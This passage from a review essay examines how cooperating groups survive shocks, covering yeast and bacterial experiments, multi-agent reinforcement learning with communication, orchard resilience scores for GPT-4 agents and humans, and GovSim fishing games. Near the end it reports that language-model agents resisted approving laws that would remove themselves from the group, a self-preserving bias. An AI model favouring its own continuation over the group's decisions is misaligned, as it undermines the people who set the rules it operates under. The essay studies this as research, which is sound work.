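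In the cooperative populations, growth slowed whenever the total population fell below a critical size. Say the death rate is 1.2 and a mutant's growth rate is 1.5 in a large population but 0.9 in a small one. The mutant can multiply and save the population if it appears early, but it dies out with the rest if it appears after the population has fallen below the critical size. A mutant that doesn't depend on others grows at 1.5 at any population size, so it can appear much later and still succeed.

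Cooperative populations were less likely to survive than non-cooperative ones. When the critical size was large, cooperative populations needed up to twice the growth rate to have the same chance of survival. Adding free riders made rescue extremely unlikely.

How strongly this counts against helping depends on how well individuals do alone. The basic comparison assumes that a solitary individual grows as fast as one in a thriving cooperative group, so cooperation is a disadvantage at low numbers and has no benefit at high ones. The runs with faster-growing cooperators relax that assumption, but they still model individuals that can live well alone, which many organisms that help one another cannot do.

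### Cells that live alone

The shock experiment with yeast on sucrose did not include a group of isolated cells. Free riders cannot substitute for one, because they depend on other cells' sugar even more than producers do. The experiment therefore shows how free riders affect a group of producers, but it doesn't show whether producers outlast cells that fend for themselves.

Other experiments come closer to that comparison. According to *Improved use of a public good*, laboratory yeast cannot grow from low density in weak sucrose solution, because each cell catches too little of the sugar it releases and other cells are too far away to make up the difference. Cells that stay attached after dividing form a clump, where each can catch sugar from its neighbours. Koschwanez, Foster and Murray (2011) found in *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* that clumps grew where single cells could not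 and competed better against free riders. This is evidence that cells can do better together than apart, but the experiments tested steadily poor conditions, not a sudden shock.

Clumping also makes cells share sugar mainly with similar cells, a mechanism the shock experiment did not include. In a shaken well, sugar goes to whichever cells are nearby, whether or not they make the enzyme. The producer populations escaped exploitation because the researchers had left out free riders, not because producers withheld sugar from them. In a clump, a cell's neighbours are its close relatives, so its sugar mostly benefits copies of the same genes, as under limited dispersal.

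Yeast cells also don't learn the way trained agents do. A cell with *SUC2* cannot stop making invertase when its neighbours exploit it, and a free rider cannot start when the population is about to collapse. The mixture adapted to slow change only because one strain outgrew the other. Agents that can change their behaviour within a lifetime might respond faster, but they could respond by helping less when help is most needed.

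### Warning signs before a collapse

The speed at which a population recovers from small disturbances may be a better guide than its size to whether it can survive a shock. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, random fluctuations in density more than quadrupled in relative size as conditions approached the tipping point, and the time they persisted rose from less than two days to more than a week.

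Chen and colleagues looked for the same signs in mixtures with free riders. They estimated what fraction of a small departure from the stable mixture remained after one day. At 1,333-fold dilution it was about 0.83, so roughly a quarter would remain after a week. The fraction approached 1 just before collapse, and at 1 a population would no longer return to the stable mixture. The fluctuations of each strain also grew larger. But they found no clear increase in the recovery time of one strain on its own, which suggests that tracking a single type can miss the danger in a group whose members interact strongly.

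### Collapse without a shock

In yeast, free riders left the population at nearly its normal size until a shock hit, but free riders can also make a population collapse without one. In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which releases enzymes that digest protein, in vessels that constantly received fresh food and lost an equal volume of culture. Two populations made up only of enzyme producers stayed dense for about eight days, while four populations that included free riders collapsed without any change in conditions.

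A likely reason for the difference is that yeast producers keep a little of the sugar they make, which gives them an advantage when they are sparse. In the model Lynn and colleagues fitted to their bacteria, producers and free riders have equal access to the digested food, but only producers spend resources on digesting it. Producers never grow faster than free riders in that model, so their share doesn't recover as the population thins out.

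Such a collapse can even help cooperation survive if the population is divided. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2017) combines a model with experiments on engineered bacteria that release a compound they need to survive an otherwise lethal stress. When free riders spread, the population shrinks. If the few survivors are then scattered among separate groups, some groups will by chance contain mostly producers, and these can grow while groups of free riders die. This effect corresponds to the between-group term of the Price equation, and it depends on the groups staying apart for long enough. A single well-mixed vessel has no separate group of producers from which the population could recover.

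## Learning groups that share information when their environment changes

Learning agents can change their behaviour when conditions change, and they can also pass on what they find out. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fleet of taxis. A taxi that finds its usual street blocked can broadcast the failed attempt, so the others can learn about the blockage without driving into it. The researchers trained groups of agents with and without such messages, changed the environment partway through training, and compared how much of their reward the groups kept.

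*Promoting Resilience of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Confusion-Based Communication* (2021) is the first of several versions of this work. Shraga and colleagues published the latest in 2025. It reports the same main results and adds one definition and a second experiment.

### A resilience level for each size of change

Let *U*(*M*) be the total reward a group earns in environment *M*, and let δ(*M*, *M*′) be the size of the change from *M* to a changed environment *M*′. A group is resilient at level *C* for changes up to size *K* if

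*U*(*M*′) ≥ *C* · *U*(*M*) whenever δ(*M*, *M*′) ≤ *K*.

The group must keep at least the fraction *C* of its original reward under every change within the limit. Suppose a group earns 100, and the three possible changes would leave it with 80, 60 and 10. Its level is 0.1, the fraction it keeps under the worst change.

Nobody can try every possible wall or every new position for a river, so the researchers also define resilience in expectation. They draw changes at random and require only that the average reward afterwards be at least *C* times the original. The same group now reaches 0.5, and readers can no longer tell from the number that one change in three nearly wipes it out. All the results below are averages of this kind.

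A change can also lower the reward that any group could earn. If a wall cuts the best possible reward from 200 to 100 and a group's reward falls from 100 to 50, the group has kept half its reward but still earns half of what is possible. Shraga and colleagues therefore add a version of the measure that first divides each reward by the best possible reward, and by that version this group has lost nothing. The experiments use the simpler version because the best possible reward is usually unknown and the correction cannot change which of two groups did better when both face the same change. It divides both groups' results by the same number.

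### How large a change is

The simplest way to measure how much an environment has changed is to count the elementary changes, such as one blocked move or one altered reward. Keren and colleagues note that this count can be low even when two environments are very different, since turning a single reward into a penalty may greatly change how agents should behave.

They used a distance that compares the two environments state by state, where a state is one complete arrangement of the game. For each state, they take the action with the largest difference between the two environments, which is

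|*r* − *r*′| + *cT*.

The first part is the difference in immediate reward. *T* measures how far apart the likely next states are, and *c* is a weight between 0 and 1. The size of the change is the sum over all states. If a change removes a 20-point reward from one state, that state adds at least 20 to the total, and states that lead to it add something too.

To change the environment, the program added random alterations until their combined size reached a limit, which the experiments set at 50, 150 or 200. An alteration could put up walls, move the agents' starting positions or the river, or move or remove apples and passengers.

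The size of a change is a sum that depends on how many states a game has and how large its rewards are, so a size of 200 means different things in different games. Even within one game, two changes of equal size can do very different damage, since a wall across the only route to the river does more damage than a wall in a corner. The measure is useful for comparing groups within a game, but not for judging which game's agents coped with the harder problem.

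### From silence to messages that reduce the group's surprise

Three of the four forms of communication rely on a measure of surprise. An agent estimates the total reward it will earn from each situation onwards. If the estimate is 50 before a move and 30 after it, the agent expected to earn 20 from the move. If it earns 10, its surprise is the error divided by the reward received, or |10 − 20| / 10 = 1. As printed, the formula is undefined when the reward is 0 and gives a negative number when the reward is negative. Zero and negative rewards are both common in these games, so the software must handle those steps differently.

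The researchers compared five conditions:

- **No communication.** Agents learn from their own experience only.
- **Influence.** Agents send messages chosen to have the largest effect on what others do next. This method comes from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others.
- **Broadcast.** Each agent sends out its most surprising experiences, and the others add them to the memory they learn from.
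- **Own surprise.** Each agent sends one symbol per step from a fixed set. The symbols have no meaning at first, and agents learn to choose those that would have reduced their own surprise one step earlier.
- **Group surprise.** This works the same way, except that agents see how surprised the others are and learn to choose symbols that would have reduced the surprise of the whole group.

Each agent had its own neural network. In this experiment, Cleanup had seven players, and the taxi game had two or three taxis on grids of 25 to 64 squares. The environment changed after the agents had reached a reasonable level of performance, at 100,000 episodes in the plotted runs, and the agents kept learning afterwards.

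### What the groups kept

The table gives averages over eight runs, with standard deviations. The last column is the original reward multiplied by the share kept after the largest changes. It is only a rough guide to what the groups earned, because multiplying two averages can give a different result from multiplying the values for each run and then averaging.

| Game and communication | Original reward | Kept, *K* = 50 | Kept, *K* = 150 | Kept, *K* = 200 | Rough reward after *K* = 200 |
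|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | | | | | |
| None | 3.56 ± 1.32 | 0.62 ± 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.14 | 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Influence | 7.49 ± 2.59 | 0.78 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.17 | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 1.9 |
| Broadcast | 4.47 ± 1.59 | 0.69 ± 0.19 | 0.40 ± 0.23 | 0.21 ± 0.17 | 0.9 |
| Own surprise | 4.81 ± 0.87 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.15 ± 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Group surprise | 11.41 ± 2.05 | 0.77 ± 0.16 | 0.43 ± 0.14 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 3.1 |
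| **Harvest** | | | | | |
| None | 128 ± 95 | 0.64 ± 0.15 | 0.38 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 32 |
| Influence | 133 ± 101 | 0.77 ± 0.13 | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.36 ± 0.11 | 48 |
| Broadcast | 169 ± 106 | 0.72 ± 0.14 | 0.48 ± 0.11 | 0.38 ± 0.13 | 64 |
| Own surprise | 132 ± 95 | 0.74 ± 0.14 | 0.52 ± 0.13 | 0.33 ± 0.12 | 43 |
| Group surprise | 187 ± 102 | 0.81 ± 0.11 | 0.48 ± 0.13 | 0.36 ± 0.12 | 67 |
| **Taxis** | | | | | |
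| None | 141 ± 41 | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.35 ± 0.17 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 38 |
| Influence | 149 ± 45 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.38 ± 0.13 | 57 |
| Broadcast | 221 ± 52 | 0.70 ± 0.11 | 0.48 ± 0.13 | 0.35 ± 0.13 | 77 |
| Own surprise | 140 ± 40 | 0.67 ± 0.11 | 0.49 ± 0.14 | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 53 |
| Group surprise | 198 ± 67 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.45 ± 0.17 | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 67 |

The clearest result is in Cleanup. After the largest changes, communicating agents that reduced the group's surprise kept 27% of their reward, while agents without communication kept 6%. The communicating group had also started with more than three times the reward, so it ended with roughly 15 times as much. It earned 3.1 after the changes, close to the 3.56 that the group without communication earned before them.

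The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Both versions of the paper state that every form of communication did better than none, but when the changes in the taxi game were small, the communicating agents that reduced their own surprise only tied with those that did not communicate, at 0.67. In Cleanup, the same method led only by 0.64 to 0.62.

Communicating groups did better than silent ones in 35 of 36 comparisons and tied in the other. This consistency is some evidence that communication helps, although the comparisons are not independent, because the four communicating groups in each game share one baseline. Most of the individual gaps are small given only eight runs. Eight gaps exceed twice their standard error (a measure of how far chance could move the gap) when calculated from the rounded figures. Five are in Cleanup, three in Harvest and none in the taxi game.

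The papers include a formula for how many runs would be enough. It gives 29 runs for at least a 90% chance of estimating the share kept to within 0.1, when results vary as much as those of the silent taxis after the largest changes. The formula is conservative, so fewer runs might be enough, but it suggests that the taxi results in particular need repeating.

In the second experiment, five agents worked in a mine where new walls represented cave-ins. A miner could extract iron alone, but gold, which was worth eight times as much, took two miners striking together. In some groups, miners shared the experiences that their own estimates had predicted least accurately. Shraga and colleagues report that these groups again kept more of their reward than groups that did not share in this way.

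### Better information or a better starting point

Communication could have helped in two ways. Agents might have told each other about the change, as in the example of the blocked street. Or communication might have made the group better before anything changed, and a better group might have been less disrupted by the change.

Cleanup gives some reason to suspect the second. Groups that earned more before the change mostly also kept a larger share of their earnings after the largest changes. The rules of the game could produce this pattern, because apples stop growing once the river is dirty enough. A group that barely keeps the river clean might lose nearly everything when a wall delays one of its cleaners, while a group that cleans more than it needs to would lose less.

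In the taxi game, by contrast, agents that reduced their own surprise performed about as well as the silent ones before the environment changed. They still kept more of their performance after the larger changes, as expected if messages help agents cope with the change itself. But the gaps are least certain in this game. One could separate the two explanations by training groups to communicate, then switching off their messages when the environment changes. If these groups still kept more of their performance than silent groups, the advantage would come from what they had learned before the change.

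The researchers averaged reward over a period after the change, while the agents were still learning, so the share of reward kept reflects both the initial loss and the speed of relearning. A group whose reward falls to zero and climbs steadily to 54% of its old level over that period averages 27%, the same as a group whose reward falls to 27% and stays there. Only a curve of reward over time can separate the two effects.

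Much of the benefit of broadcasting could come from relearning. An agent that receives the others' most surprising experiences has more to learn from than an agent with only its own, whether or not the environment has changed.

### Free advice among agents of the same kind

These experiments test whether groups that share information cope better with a changed environment. They do not directly test the claim about agents that protect or help others similar to themselves. No agent gave up reward to protect another. Sending a message did not directly reduce the sender's reward, although in Harvest or Cleanup an agent that learns where the apples are may pick one that the sender wanted. The cost of helping, as defined in Hamilton's rule, was close to zero, so even slight relatedness would be enough to justify it. In the broadcast condition, the agents did not choose whether to share, because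 the program sent their experiences for them.

All the agents in a group were of the same kind and every message went to all of them, so similarity did not affect who received help. Keren and colleagues name groups of differing agents as a next step. Researchers could then compare broadcasting to everyone with broadcasting only to similar agents, and the result is hard to guess. News of a blocked street is most useful to a taxi that would have used it, which favours telling similar agents. But similar taxis may all have been driving the same few streets, in which case a taxi with different habits would have more to tell them.

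The silent agents also shared a map, so they could get in each other's way. Some of the advantage of communicating may therefore come from reducing this interference, especially among the taxis, which were penalized heavily for collisions.

*Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Wu, Zeng and Mu, 2025) compared group learning with learning alone, using 129 agents and 43 Atari video games. In a group, 96% of the agents learned faster, and 72% learned at least 100 times as fast. About 41% reached a higher score in at most 5% of the time steps that a single agent needed. The agents differed from one another, so learners don't have to be alike to benefit from a group. However, these results concern how fast agents learn a game, and don't show how the groups would cope if the game changed.

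### Frozen policies under thirteen disturbances

Li and colleagues studied groups that stop learning once they are in use, in the large set of experiments whose main findings appeared earlier. They trained the agents in undisturbed conditions, fixed their policies, and then disturbed the groups. The agents couldn't relearn, so any recovery had to come from behaviour they already had.

The total of 82,620 experiments is the product of 18 tasks, 34 variants of the training set-up, five repetitions and 27 measurements. One measurement covered normal performance, and the other 26 covered robustness and resilience under each of 13 disturbances. This implies about 3,000 trained groups, each measured 27 times. The study took around 230,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

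Twelve of the disturbances affected what agents observed or how they acted. Some added random noise, some made the most harmful change at each step, and some used an attacker trained to do as much damage as possible over time. Each kind came in a weaker form that affected every agent and a stronger form that affected one. The thirteenth disturbance changed the environment itself, for instance by adding obstacles in a drone's path or altering the demand for electricity. The researchers tried 50 random variants of this disturbance and reported the worst result.

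Li and colleagues score resilience by restarting a group in a disturbed state, and the scores can depend on how familiar that state is. In one task, two drones coped with extra obstacles on the way to a shared goal. They did worse when restarted close to the goal without any extra obstacles. One accelerated too hard and overshot, and after it came back neither could hold a steady position. The drones always started farther away in normal runs, and Li and colleagues conclude that the policy could not distinguish the new situation from similar ones that required different actions. The drones were undamaged, so the measure detected a gap in their training.

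### Why good performance stopped predicting robustness

Li and colleagues found that normal performance was linked to both robustness and resilience, but that the link weakened fairly regularly as disturbances grew. Across the kinds of disturbance, the strength of the link was closely related to the severity of the damage, with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

Part of this pattern follows from measuring robustness by the reward earned during the disturbance rather than by the share of reward kept. If two groups normally earn 100 and 80, and a mild disturbance lowers each group's reward by at most 5, the first group still earns more. If a severe disturbance can lower reward by anywhere from 10 to 70, the order can easily reverse. Small losses therefore almost guarantee a link between normal and disturbed reward, but that link does not show that better groups lose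 less.

When agents could communicate, however, their advantage in the share of reward kept tended to grow with the size of the change. In Cleanup, agents that reduced the group's surprise kept 1.2 times the share that silent agents kept after small changes, and 4.5 times the share after the largest. The two studies are compatible because Keren and colleagues compared groups that could exchange messages with groups that could not, while Li and colleagues compared groups that differed mainly in how well their training had gone. The studies also used different disturbances. Of the 13 that Li and colleagues tested, altered environments are the most like new walls and moved rivers, and under those the link with normal performance stayed strong, with correlations above 0.88 for robustness and above 0.95 for resilience.

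Training conditions also affected which disturbances a group could withstand. Li and colleagues used three training algorithms and found no significant difference in overall robustness. But groups trained with MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while those trained with MAPPO or HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's strength to the random noise it adds to agents' actions throughout training, which gives agents practice at continuing after an action goes wrong.

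### How much depended on training settings

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single setting, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts a network, affected performance more than changing the algorithm did. Researchers usually treat such settings as technical details. The effect varied widely between tasks, and in the most sensitive ones, settings could shift normal performance by 190% and robustness by more than 1,100%, relative to the gain from training with the default settings.

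With the best settings for each task, normal performance rose by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings by their combined score on the same three measures, and picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the gain. As a partial check, they applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a separate method for making groups robust, and robustness rose by 66%, so the benefit is not confined to one training method, though the tasks were the same.

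The results also depended on when training stopped. Robustness and resilience kept changing after normal performance levelled off, so two saved copies of a group could perform alike in normal conditions but differently under stress. Keeping the copy with the best combined score, instead of the last one, raised robustness by about 14% on average and the other two measures by less than 3%. Having all agents share one network lowered all three measures on average, although it helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents had similar jobs.

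In the communication experiment, a difference between two conditions may partly reflect how well the training settings suited each one. Agents that learn to send symbols have an extra output to train and an extra reward to pursue, so settings that suit them may not suit silent agents. In Cleanup, the gap after the largest changes is wide enough that tuning the silent group better might narrow it but not close it. The taxi gaps are small enough that tuning alone could remove them. A fair comparison would search for good settings as thoroughly for the silent group as for the groups that communicate.

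## Shared resources hit by losses and by overharvesting newcomers

The communication experiments averaged a group's reward over a period after each change, which mixes the size of the initial loss with the speed of recovery. In *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that measures both the loss and the recovery across several aspects of a group's welfare. They tried it on agents harvesting a shared orchard. In some runs the orchard suddenly lost apples, and in others two bots arrived and picked apples without restraint.

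### A score from two curves

For each aspect of welfare, the researchers plot one curve from disturbed runs and a reference curve from undisturbed runs. They divide the time after a shock into a decline, which ends at the group's lowest point, and a recovery, which ends when the group should have settled again. *F* is the area under the disturbed curve during the decline, divided by the area under the reference curve over the same steps. *G* is the same ratio for the recovery. If the shock comes at step *s*, the decline lasts *D* steps and the recovery lasts *R* steps, the score is

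(*s* + *FD* + *GR*) / (*s* + *D* + *R*).

This is an average over time in which every step before the shock counts as 1. Suppose a group performs at 0.6 of its reference level during a decline of 50 steps and at 0.8 during a recovery of 200 steps. If the shock comes at step 250, the score is (250 + 30 + 160)/500 = 0.88. If it comes at step 50, the score is (50 + 30 + 160)/300 = 0.80. The damage is the same, but the later shock gives a higher score because the average includes more undisturbed time. If the average left out the steps before the shock, the score would be 0.76 in both cases. Scores are therefore comparable only between groups hit at the same moment. The formula also leaves out the size of the change, which the *C* and *K* measure of Keren and colleagues includes.

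To reward groups that learn to cope, the researchers combine the scores from two successive shocks by averaging them and multiplying the result by 1 plus the second score minus the first. Scores of 0.6 and then 0.8 give 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, while the reverse order gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. But if *s* counts from the start of the run, groups score higher on later shocks anyway, so a group can earn the bonus without learning anything. A group that scores 0.80 and then 0.88 gets 0.84 × 1.08 = 0.91, higher than its score for either shock.

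The last step takes the harmonic mean of four welfare scores: apples per agent, trees per agent, how equally agents share the harvest, and how hungry they are. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a low score pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.60. A group whose trees have died therefore can't make up for the loss by sharing the remaining apples equally.

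### Lost apples and greedy bots

The orchard comes from Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of test games for groups of agents. As in Harvest, apples grow back faster where more remain, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears permanently.

The researchers compared two kinds of agents. Some had trained by reinforcement learning for 1.28 million steps, each with its own neural network and a reward of 1 for every apple eaten. The others had no training in the orchard and ran on GPT-4, a language model that much stronger models have since replaced. A program described each agent's surroundings in words, and GPT-4 planned the agent's moves using a memory of earlier events.

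In nine scenarios, apples vanished once (at step 250), twice (at steps 50 and 250) or three times (at steps 50, 250 and 400). At each loss, each apple had a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of vanishing, though every tree kept at least one. In three further scenarios, two bots arrived at step 100 and stayed for 25, 50 or 75 steps. The GPT-4 agents took turns in rounds, so the researchers converted their step times into rounds. Each result is an average of five episodes.

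Scores generally fell as losses became larger or more frequent, and they fell more steeply for the GPT-4 agents than for the trained agents. The trained agents also generally scored higher under these losses. When the bots joined, however, the GPT-4 agents scored higher in all three scenarios. Both kinds of agents did worse the longer the bots stayed.

Some results ran against the trend. With the mildest losses, the trained agents scored higher after three losses than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues take this as a sign that the group had become more tolerant of shocks. The bonus for later shocks could produce the same pattern without that, and so could chance, given only five episodes. The trained agents also scored lower after two mild losses than after two medium ones, which is hard to explain by learning.

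The researchers also suggest that the GPT-4 agents adapted to the bots. In one plotted scenario, their apple supply moved back towards its reference curve after the bots left, while in a plot for the trained agents it kept falling at the same rate. But each kind of agent was compared with its own reference curve. The GPT-4 agents picked apples quickly regardless of how many were left, so two extra pickers may have made less difference to them. Suppose one group would normally keep 40 apples and another 10, and bots reduce these numbers to 20 and 8. The second group's ratio to its normal supply is 0.8 and the first's is 0.5, although the second has fewer than half as many apples left.

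An agent in the orchard helps others by leaving apples on a tree, which benefits whoever comes past next, including a bot. It has no way to feed a particular agent. The study also had no isolated agents, each with its own trees, to compare with the groups.

### Humans and language models on one scale

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) used the orchard again in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, this time with human players. They compared humans with GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. A bot that harvested without restraint was present throughout every episode, so the groups faced a permanent free rider as well as sudden losses. The yeast experiment also combined free riders with a shock, but its free riders were already part of a stable mixture when the shock came.

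The orchard had six trees and room for 64 apples. All groups played nine scenarios in the same order, from one mild loss to three severe ones. Humans who could communicate sent voice messages of up to ten seconds, and the GPT-4 agents sent texts of up to 50 words. After each scenario, the GPT-4 agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and kept the most useful answers in memory.

The human groups scored higher overall, and their scores changed little as losses became more severe. Communication helped the humans only slightly. GPT-4 agents without communication did much worse as the scenarios got harder. With communication, they kept high scores in several intermediate scenarios, but their scores fell sharply when losses were both frequent and severe.

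Because the scenarios always came in the same order, practice and difficulty rose together. The humans' steady scores could mean that severe losses did them little harm, or that experience made up for the harm.

The researchers also replaced the separate reference curves with one reference level for all four groups. For each aspect of welfare, they took the median over time of each group's average curve and then the median of those four values. This removes the advantage of a low starting point, but a high score may now mean that a group had more apples throughout, whether or not it withstood the shock better. If the common level is 20 apples, for example, a group that falls from 40 apples to 24 gets a ratio of 1.2 despite losing 40% of its apples, while a group that falls from 16 to 14 gets 0.7 despite losing only 12.5%.

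The humans left more apples and trees than the GPT-4 agents did, while equality and the time between meals were similar. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 agents tended to take the last apple on a tree, while humans left it. The result is good evidence that these humans managed the orchard better, but weaker evidence about how much each group lost when apples vanished.

The printed formula also mistakenly multiplies by the length of each phase twice, which would give scores far above 1. The reported scores are in the expected range, so the researchers presumably averaged the ratio over each phase.

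In a second series, humans played for 1,000 steps, four times as long as before, with apples growing back more slowly. The GPT-4 agents did not take part because they had consistently exhausted the orchard before step 250 in the shorter games. Human groups that could communicate scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. Groups that could not communicate also did well, apart from one noticeable drop. The number of apples fell to about a quarter of the orchard's capacity, but about 60% of the trees survived.

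One result from the human games comes closer to selective helping. Apples were divided slightly less equally when players could communicate, and the researchers suggest this may be because the players kept the bot away from the trees. If so, they protected the orchard for one another by excluding an outsider, which they recognised by its behaviour. Researchers could test this with a record of whom the players attacked. The messages offer little evidence of an organised defence, since most described the surroundings and few proposed a joint plan or an agreement.

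### Rewards learned from resilient episodes

The score can also guide training. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used it to find a reward function that makes agents harvest sustainably. They started with two agents on an 8-by-8 grid with a single tree of 16 apples. The agents moved at random through 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, and some apples disappeared at step 500.

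The researchers ranked the episodes by resilience score and fitted a reward function that would give the more resilient episodes a higher total. In one version, the fitting procedure counts an error if the more resilient episode of a pair doesn't earn at least 1 point more than the other. If it earns 5 points and the other earns 4.4, the gap is 0.6 and the error is 0.4. New agents then trained on this reward alone or on this reward combined with a point for each apple they ate.

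Some reward functions produced high resilience scores by making agents eat very little, like the do-nothing agents in Shraga and colleagues' argument. The researchers therefore chose among 27 versions based on the amount eaten and the tree's survival as well as resilience. The best version combined the learned reward with the agent's own apples. The learned reward used six hand-picked features, including the number of apples left and how close each of the two agents was to an apple.

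The trained agents played 500 test episodes of 5,000 steps with three disturbances. Some apples disappeared at step 1,250, apple growth slowed for a time from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900. Agents with the combined reward ate the last apple in only 13.2% of episodes. They ate more in total and had longer episodes than agents using any of the three alternatives: random movement, ordinary training with a point per apple, and QMIX, which trains a team's policies together. Their resilience score was significantly higher than with the first two alternatives but not significantly different from the score with QMIX.

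A larger version with four agents and three trees gave a similar result. The agents ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes with the combined reward and in 25 of 50 with ordinary training. Episodes lasted an average of 1,923 steps with the combined reward and 1,450 with ordinary training, out of a possible 2,000. The resilience scores were 0.889 and 0.814, respectively, but they varied so much between episodes that the difference was not significant.

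These experiments give clearer evidence that a suitable reward can prevent collapse than that it improves the resilience score. The agents became less likely to destroy their food supply, which matters for robustness even if the average score barely changes.

Like the inclusive reward of Rosseau and colleagues, the learned reward can let an agent benefit from its partner's situation, because the features describe both agents. But it does not take similarity into account, and with only two agents on the grid, each has only one possible partner. The random movement of one agent would have been a useful test of how a group copes when a member fails, but the overall scores combine it with the other two disturbances. There is also no comparison with isolated agents, which two agents with separate trees would have provided.

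### A greedy newcomer at the lake

An earlier experiment with language models used a newcomer that could talk to the group. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, in which five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river for up to 12 months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents catch what they want and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to that limit. When the lake is full, the agents can take a total of 50 tons a month without reducing the stock. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

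Among fifteen models from that period, GPT-4o did best. Its groups lasted all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, while smaller models often emptied the lake in the first month. For the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing the resource. A fifth agent, which had no information about the group's history, then joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others.

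| | Five ordinary agents | Four agents and a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average survival (months) | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average catch per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality (100 = equal catches) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

Each of the three settings had five runs, so the survival rates are 8 of 15 runs and 5 of 15. A difference of three runs could easily be chance, though catch and equality also fell. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then took less after the others explained their rules.

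The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the newcomer's greed from that of its late arrival. The ordinary groups had five members from the start, so even a well-meaning fifth agent that arrived late might have disrupted the group's arrangement. Piatti and colleagues could have checked this by adding a newcomer with ordinary instructions.

All five agents ran on the same model, but the newcomer had a different goal and different knowledge. The original four did not help only each other, since the newcomer could also catch the fish they left in the lake. There were also no agents fishing alone in separate lakes to compare them with.

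### Laws for a shrinking lake

In a newer version of GovSim, agents can agree to actually transfer resources. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law could limit catches, redistribute savings or remove a member. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round for 12 rounds and starved if neither its catch nor its savings covered this.

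Rehm tested eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Qwen and Mistral, with five runs each. When fish were plentiful, no agent starved during the 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75.0% of runs with them, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity shrank until it could yield only 28 units a round, while five agents needed 35. At least one agent starved in all 40 runs without laws and in all but one of the runs with laws.

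The yield of 28 units is exactly enough for four agents. A group could survive by removing one member or by finding another 7 units a round. In one set of runs, Rehm gave the groups a treasury of 100 units, which would cover a shortfall of 7 for 14 rounds if the agents managed the lake well. The agents had to pass a law to use it. With the treasury, 11 of 40 runs avoided starvation, and in ten of these all five agents remained.

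Allowing the agents to reason at greater length also raised the number of successful runs to 11 of 40, but all 11 groups had excluded some of their members. Rehm's main measure doesn't count deliberate removal as starvation, so it gives this set the same survival rate as the other, which mostly kept its members. A measure of robustness would need to account for who is left to capture this difference.

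Agents often proposed to remove a member but rarely approved it. In a separate test, Rehm found that the same law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would immediately remove, and 55% of the time when removal would come later. In seven of the eight models, agents were less willing to approve their own proposal when the preview showed that it would remove them than when it would remove another agent.

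The treasury runs come closest of the lake experiments to testing mutual aid, because stored resources could carry a group through a shortage. But the experimenter supplied the treasury, so the runs do not show that agents would save for each other in good times. The redistribution laws also helped members by rule, with no separate condition for similar and dissimilar recipients. The groups without laws still shared the lake, so they were not isolated agents.

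### Altruists under slow and fast growth

The amount of restraint that helps a group depends on how quickly its resource grows back. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, compared populations of ten altruists, ten selfish agents, or five of each. Each population shared a lake that could hold 300 fish. At half capacity, where the fish stock grew fastest, it gained 15 fish a round in a harsh setting and 45 in a rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per agent.

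In the first experiments, agents followed fixed rules for fishing, punishing and copying successful neighbours. Altruists fished with an effort between 0.2 and 0.5, and selfish agents between 0.7 and 1. Across 100 runs per condition, altruistic populations lasted longest in the harsh setting because they left enough fish to breed. In the rich setting, mixed populations did best. Altruists there sometimes starved although the lake was well stocked, while agents in mixed populations had a wider range of behaviours to copy from successful neighbours.

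Restraint may not explain the whole difference. The text describes altruists as more willing to punish overfishing, but the parameter table gives them a punishment probability of 0 to 0.1, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for selfish agents. If the simulation used the table's values, the selfish populations also had more punishment.

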